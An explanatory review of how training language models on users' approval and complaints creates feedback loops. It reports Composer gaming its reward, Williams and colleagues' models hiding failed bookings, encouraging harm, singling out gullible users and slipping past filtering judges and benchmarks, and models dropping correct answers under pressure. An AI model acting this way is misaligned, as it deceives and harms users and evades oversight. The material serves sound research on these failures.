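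With the stricter program, four of five models scored 53 to 60 points after two weeks, close to the 63 points of models that learned from true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so they supplied only about two lessons a day. By day 60 the four models had fallen to between 9 and 22 points, although at least 90% of their lessons were successes. Kongsilp could not explain the decline, but accurate feedback may not be enough if there is too little of it.

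A model can also exploit gaps between what users want and what the reward measures. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Cursor's coding model Composer. Composer issues commands to open files or run programs, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid commands. The model learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

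Even honest user feedback may measure something other than the model's quality. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% when Microsoft's engineers stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, without changing the model. If they had released a new model at the same time, people could easily have credited it with the drop. For completions in an earlier version of Copilot, GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports both a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. Short, obvious suggestions can raise the acceptance rate, but they add less to the amount of code that people keep.

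### Careless and hostile users

Jin and colleagues found that most of their method's benefit depended on removing bad data. Without filtering, training on users' feedback raised scores by 2.5 points on a test built from real users' requests and by 3.3 points on standard tests. When a reward model filtered out poor requests and rewrites that did not improve on the original reply, the gains rose to 23.4 and 17.7 points.

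The role-playing game seems to show the opposite. When Shuster and colleagues removed the conversations with the lowest writing scores, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.7%. The results probably differ because the data is used differently in training. A dull line from a player still shows how players talk, but a confused or harmful request can turn a good reply into a bad one and teach the model to prefer the bad one.

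The number of lessons matters too. In Kongsilp's experiments, a model that learned from users had at most six lessons on its first night, so one failure could make up most of that night's training. Seven of 20 such models learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended near zero. In a product with millions of users, a single bad lesson has little effect, but a very active minority could still have too much influence. Meta limits each character to 3% of the conversations it samples, however popular the character is. Jin and colleagues found that feedback from 1,268 people improved the model more than an equal amount from ten. None of this evidence covers coordinated attempts to mislead a model, which could look like broad agreement among users.

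### A check from outside the loop

More data from a feedback loop will not reveal that the loop's own signal is wrong, as it was in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew. An outside check, such as the tests Cursor runs before each release of Composer, may reveal the error. Microsoft trains its Copilot editing model on another AI model's verdicts and checks it by measuring programmers' behaviour in randomised trials. In the latest comparison, dismissed suggestions per user fell by 10.1%, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of measures tested.

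An outside check can catch problems like the one in Meta's twelfth version. On users' conversations, the reward model preferred this version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. The randomised trial then found almost no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth. The model had learned to score well with the reward model in ways that people did not like, such as using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

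The check also needs updating. Meta trained a reward model on annotators' choices up to September 2024. The model predicted 61% of the choices they made in live chats in that month's batch, but only 50–51% in three later batches that year, which is about chance.

Outside tests should also cover skills that users rarely exercise. Kongsilp trained some customer-service agents only on conversations that had truly succeeded. About three-quarters of these concerned airlines, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised, and became worse overall. Meta's characters had a similar weakness before launch. The seventh version solved 50.5% of problems on a mathematics test, against 68.0% for the standard model of the same size. Engagement figures would not have shown this weakness,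 though it may not matter to someone chatting with a fantasy character.

### Benefit or attachment

Many of these systems treat continued use as a sign of quality. This is reasonable for a game, since people play for fun, but a more enjoyable system is not necessarily a better one. Shuster and colleagues found that their larger model contradicted itself less and kept to its role better than the smaller one. However, crowdworkers flagged the larger model's lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often, and its continue rate was 3.2 points lower. A loop that maximised the continue rate would have chosen the smaller model, even though it contradicted itself and broke role more often.

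People may use a tool less when it works better. Someone who gets a correct answer at once has no reason to send a second message, and Cursor improved its suggestions partly by making fewer of them. Engagement is hardest to interpret in social chat, because people may return for company they value or because they find it hard to stop. Nie and colleagues describe the product's purposes as entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they assessed their models on engagement, safety and steerability (how well characters follow their instructions). A seven-day trial is also too short to show whether a habit benefits the user.

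To tell whether users benefit from a system or are just attached to it, a developer needs a measure that can improve even when use falls. For a coding assistant, one such measure is the share of its code that programmers keep. For a social chatbot, researchers could randomly assign people to different versions and ask them months later whether they are less lonely and whether they think the time was well spent. If a version raises use but doesn't improve these outcomes, the feedback loop is virtuous only if judged by engagement.

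## What training on users' approval teaches a system

People usually rate a chatbot's reply before they know whether it will turn out to be useful. A traveller can see at once whether an itinerary is clear and friendly, but she finds out whether the museum is open only when she gets there. A system that trains on her first judgement learns to write replies that look good when rated. Many of these are also useful, so training on approval can improve a system. But it also produces more replies that users like at first and are later disappointed by.

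### Approval now and benefit later

For two weeks, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their everyday chatbot conversations twice. A browser extension requested one rating during or just after the conversation and another when an apparently related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Across 71 pairs of ratings, trust fell 32 times and rose eight times, while accuracy ratings fell 20 times and rose three times. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had described a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence until one of them pointed out that the employer had repealed it. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people.

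A model trained only on the first rating can learn to exploit this difference. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop in which a customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the specifications of three televisions, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a television without the feature is worth −1. Buying one with the feature is worth the lowest price of any suitable television divided by the price paid, which is at most 1.

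A language model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations, without knowing how the purchase had turned out. As the chatbot trained on these choices, customers' satisfaction rose and their real benefit fell. One trained chatbot reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average benefit was −0.71. The benefit of a purchase can't fall below −1, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

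A short calculation shows how repeated training can widen the gap. Suppose replies differ in two independent ways, in how useful they are (x) and in how much they please beyond their usefulness (y). The user's approval is x + y. The later benefit is x − cy, where c is the harm that each unit of extra pleasing does, for instance through false hope. If training keeps the replies with the highest approval, and x and y follow bell curves, then:

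change in approval is proportional to var(x) + var(y)

change in later benefit is proportional to var(x) − c·var(y)

Here var is the variance, which measures how much the replies differ. Approval rises in every round, but benefit rises only while replies still differ enough in usefulness. Suppose c is 0.5 and each new version reproduces the best-rated sixteenth of the previous version's replies. If both variances are 1, a round of training adds 2.8 to approval and 0.7 to benefit. After several rounds the model may be nearly as useful as it can get, so its replies differ less in usefulness. If var(x) has fallen to 0.25 and the other variance is still 1, another round adds 2.2 to approval but reduces benefit by 0.4. Training on approval can therefore improve a system at first and later make it worse, even if the same users keep rating replies in the same way.

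### Collect, label, update, repeat

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this kind of selection over many rounds. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose safety training made it behave almost entirely well in most of their tests. Each round had three steps:

1. The current model talked with simulated users, starting from a pool of about 128,000 different openings.
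2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The sixteenth of the conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up, and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs-down.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only examples marked good or bad, made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

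The updated model then held the next round's conversations. Williams and colleagues continued until the ratings stopped rising, in four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To hide the failure |
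| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Holds a political opinion | Strong agreement | To agree with even the most extreme opinions |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to hide the missing stock.

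The booking assistant shows most clearly how a system can learn to deceive without anyone wanting it to. Users could see the conversation but not the tool's error message. When the assistant admitted the error, users tended to rate it poorly, so it learned to avoid complaints. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or carried on as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more details. It also tried to talk users out of the booking, asking one whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

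All three tactics work because users give their rating before they can discover the truth. The customers in Kongsilp's experiments who thanked an agent for cancellations it had never made didn't know the truth either. Kongsilp points out that a user's reaction contains no information the user didn't have. In 97 two-week runs of Kongsilp's simulated shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have worse final results (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). In the booking experiment, failures passed as successes in the ratings, and a lie earned a higher rating than an honest report of the same failure.

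The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one over three times the size of the Llama model.

### Singling out 2% of users

In those runs every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is especially unrealistic in therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users they call "gameable", who gave high ratings to encouragement of harmful behaviour, with users who gave high ratings to good advice. Each conversation began with a profile, like the notes in a chatbot's memory, implying that the user was either gullible and dependent or able to make independent decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while continuing to give everyone else appropriate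 advice.

A small share of users can have this effect partly because the selection step counts only the top sixteenth of conversations (6.25%) as thumbs-up. If gameable users give harmful encouragement the highest ratings, 2% of users can supply almost a third of the positive examples.

The model also needs a way to recognise these users. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. The reply then raises expected approval only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. Since other users are 49 times as common, the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as likely to appear for a gameable user as for another user. A profile that describes someone as easily led can be such a clue.

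The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In another test, half the users were gameable and the two groups' profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned from descriptions of character. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by how they continued. It gave harmful encouragement in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The model had mistaken some of the others for people who would reward harmful advice.

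Combining memory with retraining is risky because the model learns from retraining that a certain kind of person rewards a certain kind of reply, and can use memory to identify such people. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its reply. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

### Remedies that can hide the problem

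Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the damage by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They used two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. Even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful encouragement in therapy conversations, probably because safety training hardly conflicts with training on users' approval. A model can refuse the typical dangerous request in a safety collection and still encourage a lonely gambler who has asked for support.

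The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove those it considered harmful before training. Williams and colleagues tried giving this model a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case, and combining them did not reliably help.

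In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, so the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. This deception was subtler, because a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket does not exist, while someone who decides against a trip after a few doubtful remarks about the weather may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

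Harmful behaviour can get past a judge in two ways. In the booking and action-advice settings, the judge often failed to detect it. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model learned from the borderline conversations that remained. Filtering removes the worst replies but doesn't change how the rest are ranked. If users rate more extreme replies higher, the highest-rated replies left will be those just mild enough to pass the judge.

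Standard tests did little to reveal the harmful behaviour. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the scores would have thought the problem was fixed. General benchmarks contain few conversations with the kind of person the model has learned to treat differently.

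Williams and colleagues asked a model trained with users, 10% of whom were gameable, to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive that user. The training had not included written reasoning, so these justifications developed without being directly rewarded. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply, and the researchers examined it only qualitatively, but it suggests that a well-meaning explanation is weak evidence of good advice.

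The main limit of all these experiments is that the users were language models told what to reward, so the results don't show how many real people reward harmful replies, or how strongly. Some of the settings were also contrived. The booking tool failed every time, and users who tried something harmful had a good experience right afterwards. Williams and colleagues trained on only one or two of the model's replies per conversation, because training on longer conversations was unstable, so they could not test slow manipulation over many exchanges.

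The 2% result makes the first objection less serious, because a few users who respond badly are enough for harm if the model can identify them. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which training on real people's judgements taught models to persuade people that wrong answers were right. This study supports the general mechanism, but not the more extreme behaviour in the therapy setting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

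The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew is a case with real users, about 500 million a week at the time. The new version of the model, GPT-4o, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also brought in newer data and changed how the model used memory. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the calculation above, this corresponds to giving pleasing more weight relative to usefulness.

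OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. But the comparison relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which are much the same kind of evidence as the new reward used.

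In the third check, expert testers talked with the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

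The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce even subtle changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

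These measures address the causes that OpenAI identified, especially the rule that good approval figures can no longer override other concerns. In the same statement, OpenAI also promised to let users choose among default personalities and influence the chatbot through feedback during a conversation. This added personalisation could help people who dislike flattery, but it also lets people who enjoy agreement ask for more of it.

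OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements. Because it made several changes at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. The episode shows that including users' approval in the reward can contribute to sycophancy. It doesn't show a complete feedback loop, because OpenAI withdrew the update before users' changed behaviour could affect another round of training.

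### Users' trust in a flattering model

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) study how flattery affects users. They first measured how readily 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, take the user's side. All were sycophantic to some degree (Associated Press, 2026). On general requests for advice and posts from an online forum, the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did (Stanford, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, 2026).

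The forum posts came from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts where the community had decided that the poster was. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. Another set contained more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone. Among replies that explicitly supported or opposed the act, 47% endorsed it. Most replies did neither, so the share of all replies that endorsed the act was much lower.

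Two experiments then tested the effect on people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read an AI reply that said they were in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. The table gives the average answers of people who received supportive replies, relative to those who received critical ones.

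| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions about whether participants should apologise, act to improve the situation and change their own behaviour. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect. A warm or machine-like tone made no difference to how people judged the conflict, so making a chatbot sound less friendly would not solve the problem.

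The experiments compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise, rather than from the supportive one making them less willing. In the second experiment nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may not have owed an apology. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions after one session, not what they went on to do. The supportive chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users about as often as commercial models did.

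The comparison with a critical chatbot also helps reconcile these results with those of Naveed and Fain, who found that people did not rate the sycophantic assistants significantly higher than the ordinary one. Ordinary models already agree with users a great deal, so people may not reward additional flattery much, but they do give a model lower ratings for telling them they are wrong.

Participants described the supportive and the critical AI as objective equally often. People often seek advice to get an outside view, so they have a reason to become more confident if they mistake flattery for an independent judgement. They could have discounted the flattery if they had recognised it. The mistake was easy to make because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The reply called his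 actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

These preferences can reinforce the model's agreement in several ways. Higher ratings feed directly into the reward, making agreement more likely in the next version. People who return raise the usage figures, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep the behaviour. They also bring the model more of their conflicts, perhaps instead of taking them to friends who might object. A person who has become surer of being right may describe the next quarrel more one-sidedly, which gives the model more to agree with.

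The last of these steps is a reasonable guess that Cheng and colleagues did not test. In the two-variable model, Williams and colleagues' simulations and the GPT-4o update are evidence that the user's influence on the system (b) can be large. Cheng and colleagues show that agreement changes people's beliefs and wins their trust. But the system's influence on the user (c) depends on whether agreement also makes people want more of it next time, and their study does not establish whether it does.

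### Asking after the consequences are known

One remedy for people rating too early is to ask them later, but waiting weeks for each rating would slow training, and letting people suffer from bad advice to collect data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the outcome, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the customer decides what to buy, a language model predicts what would happen next, for instance that the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution. The evaluator sees this outcome before judging the conversation.

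The results for the simulated shop were very different:

| When the evaluator judged the conversation | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, yet most of the improvement remained. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer about the product, so although errors in the simulation add noise, the chatbot cannot increase its reward by making them worse.

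Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
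| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With the first chatbot, people did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Yet the ratings people gave before the outcome were almost equal, so an A/B test based only on those ratings would have given no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. A standard sycophancy benchmark, which measures how often a model's answer changes when the user's stated preference changes, also showed little difference. The rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training on hindsight.

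How far ahead the evaluator can see matters a great deal. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains when two systems are compared with N steps of hindsight. If each step further into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the error is at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the total reward can be at most 10. The error can reach 9 with no hindsight beyond the first step, 3.1 with ten further steps and 0.05 with 50. These are worst cases, but they show that a short delay guarantees little when consequences arrive slowly. In Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, for example, simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity at first, so a rating taken soon afterwards would have rewarded the advice to try it, and only a much later one could have reflected an addiction.

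Hindsight also shows people only the consequences of what they did. In the experiment with human shoppers, those who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have escaped blame. The filtered booking assistant could do the same by discouraging trips. Someone who decides not to apologise to a friend sees the friendship weaken but never learns what an apology would have changed. A simulation could show what would have happened, but predicting a friend's reaction is much harder than checking a television's specifications.

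Real delayed ratings are hard to collect. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid their participants and sent automatic reminders, but still obtained second ratings for only 71 of 182 conversations. Asking for ratings can also change how users judge the chatbot. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily it affirmed her, and she became more critical of its praise. That is probably good for her, but it makes her later ratings a poor guide to how people judge a chatbot when nobody asks them to reflect.

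The system may also have changed the user by the time he gives a delayed rating. The man who quarrelled with his brother could go a year without speaking to him and still be grateful to the chatbot, because he now believes the break was right. Delaying the rating corrects for users' mistaken expectations about what will happen, but not for changes in what they want.

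## Negative reinforcement: learning from complaints and relief

A driver who fastens his seat belt to stop a warning chime is more likely to fasten it next time. This is negative reinforcement, because the action removes something unpleasant. At first the driver escapes the chime after it starts, and later he avoids it by buckling up before he starts the engine.

Negative reinforcement can be helpful, as when the seat-belt chime makes driving safer. Many harmful spirals work differently, though some writers use the term loosely for all of them. For example, a user who returns to a chatbot because he enjoys its flattery is learning by positive reinforcement. Removing the flattery would weaken his habit, but it might do little for someone who returns because the chatbot quiets a worry.

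Both users and systems can learn by negative reinforcement. For a language model, a complaint is "unpleasant" only in the sense that training gives a lower reward to replies that users complain about.

### A trap that trains both sides

The psychologist Gerald Patterson described how two people can train each other through negative reinforcement. *Epidemiological research on parent–child conflict in the United States* traces his coercion theory to the mid-1960s, when researchers in Oregon began observing families directly to find out why some children remain aggressive.

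In a typical coercive cycle, a mother tells her son to turn off a game and he starts shouting. When she drops the demand, he stops shouting. Both are then more likely to do the same next time, because his shouting removed the demand and her retreat removed the shouting. If she holds out for ten minutes and then gives in, he learns to shout for ten minutes. According to a review of early conduct problems in the *Annual Research Review*, such cycles can persist and escalate as children grow, and eventually spread to their interactions with teachers and other children.

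Studies that follow families over time have found influence from parent to child and from child to parent, but not always both. *Bidirectional Effects between Parenting and Aggressive Child Behavior* reports that ineffective discipline is associated with more aggression in children, and that children's aggression predicts more psychological control by parents, as perceived by the children. Among adolescent girls, however, problem behaviour predicted a fall in the support and control they perceived from their parents, but perceived parenting did not predict problem behaviour.

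These findings fit coercion theory but don't isolate its central step, in which giving in reinforces hostility. A study of couples aged 14 to 18 came closer by finding that boys were violent more often in couples who reported more giving in. But as *Does Coercive Process Play a Role in Teen Dating Violence?* points out, that study did not examine whether giving in acted as reinforcement. The theory predicts more specifically that people become hostile when hostility makes the other person back down more reliably than calmer behaviour does.

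A chatbot and its user can reinforce each other's bad habits in the same way. Suppose a man asks whether antibiotics will cure his cold, and the chatbot correctly says no. He objects, and the chatbot concedes that they might help. His objection has removed an unwelcome answer, so he is more likely to object again. If the company trains the chatbot on complaints, the chatbot also becomes more likely to yield to him and to other users.

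### Ten rounds of complaints

Suppose that holding to a correct answer draws a complaint 40% of the time and yielding draws one 10% of the time. If each complaint costs one unit of reward, yielding has an average advantage of 0.3. Under a simple learning rule, each round of training multiplies the odds of yielding by e raised to that advantage:

odds of yielding after n rounds = starting odds × e^(0.3n)

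A model that abandons a correct answer 10% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 9. Ten rounds multiply those odds by e³, or about 20, which raises them to 2.2 to 1. The model then abandons a correct answer about 69% of the time.

This calculation keeps the user's behaviour fixed. If users learn that complaining works, they will complain more often when the model holds firm. The last two columns of the table assume that the chance of a complaint about a held answer rises by five percentage points each round. All the numbers are illustrative.

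| Rounds | Yielding, users unchanged | Complaints, users unchanged | Yielding, users learn | Complaints, users learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 37% | 10% | 37% |
| 5 | 33% | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| 10 | 69% | 19% | 95% | 14% |

When users learn, complaints first rise and then fall well below their starting level. Users have become much more willing to complain, but the model now gives in so often that they rarely need to. A company that tracked only complaints would see this as an improvement. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant similarly avoided complaints by hiding its failures.

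### How often models give in

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in 2023, asking "are you sure?" made ten models change an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks. A user who keeps objecting puts more pressure on a model than this single question does.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was certain of something false and never conceded. The simulated user answered each reply with a new one-sentence objection, for up to 25 turns. A judge model recorded a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false belief as a general truth. One set of 100 questions contained factual errors and another contained stereotypes.

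| Model | Factual errors: collapse within 5 turns | Factual errors: within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Stereotypes: within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

For each model, the figures for factual errors include two to eight questions where the model's first reply already lacked the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own result is less certain. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100 turns.

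Models often yielded without any sign that the user had persuaded them. When Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning, they still found the correct position there in 50% to 89% of the cases where it yielded, depending on the model and the type of question. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

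Emotional appeals were the most effective form of pressure. The model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 21.6% for plain objections and 20.0% for faulty logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so some of the difference may come from when it used each one. Most real users would also give up sooner. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive objections with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate within five turns fell from 50% to 20%.

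Learning from complaints is only one possible source of this behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared saved versions of open models from successive stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model. In one model family, yielding peaked after the model learned to imitate example conversations, and training on preferences between replies then reduced it. In another family, yielding rose at every stage.

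Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. When given increasingly elaborate rebuttals, base models abandoned correct answers more often than finished models did. Although this seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, the rebuttals supplied arguments and citations, and Yao and colleagues also found that base models defer to claims in a prompt. Neither study isolates training on complaints from real users, but they show that a model may yield readily before any user has complained, so a loop of complaints can start above the 10% in the example.

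### Relief and the user's habit

Turning to a chatbot can also ease loneliness, doubt or anxiety. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* describes how this may create a loop in which distress leads a person to seek reassurance, the reassurance brings relief, and the relief strengthens the habit of seeking reassurance.

The clearest case is obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing, repetitive thoughts and perform compulsions to relieve them. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains how reassurance can interfere with the standard treatment. In that treatment, a woman who fears infection from door handles might touch one and then neither wash nor ask anyone whether she is safe. She expects to fall ill but doesn't, and the difference teaches her that she can tolerate the doubt. If she asks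 a chatbot and it reassures her, her anxiety falls before she can learn this.

Relatives can reassure her too, but they get tired and may refuse. A chatbot answers immediately, and she can rephrase her question until the answer fits her exact fear. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. They propose experiments that vary how certain, fast and specific the answers are while keeping their source the same.

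There is more direct evidence that people use chatbots in this way. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts from an online OCD forum and found new obsessions and compulsions involving AI. Such posts can't show how common the problem is, since people who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman in her mid-20s who came to depend on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret social situations and make decisions, and felt increasingly uncomfortable doing these things alone. She had an anxiety disorder and depression, so this single case can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of her illness.

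Surveys have the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* links dependence to anxiety, but anxious students may turn to chatbots more. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, but among the users, those more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier.

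The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, for example warmer and more willing to talk about itself. They also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or politics.

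People who discussed emotional topics relied more on the chatbot, which meant wanting to bring it their problems and acting on what it told them. The difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, even though people rated the emotional conversations as less helpful than the political ones. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended increased over the month, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

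Participants' attachment grew while their enjoyment fell, as one would expect if relief maintained the habit more than pleasure did. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can regret the end of any routine. The trial also fixed how often people talked, so it could not show whether relief would have brought them back more often. An experiment on negative reinforcement would have to vary the relief and then let people choose whether to return.

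### Avoidance that preserves its own error

Someone who always seeks reassurance never finds out that the doubt would have passed without it. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a more general form of this problem, the "hot stove effect". The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on any stove lid again, even a cold one. People who overestimate an option try it again and discover their mistake, while those who underestimate it stay away and don't. Denrell and March show that this creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options.

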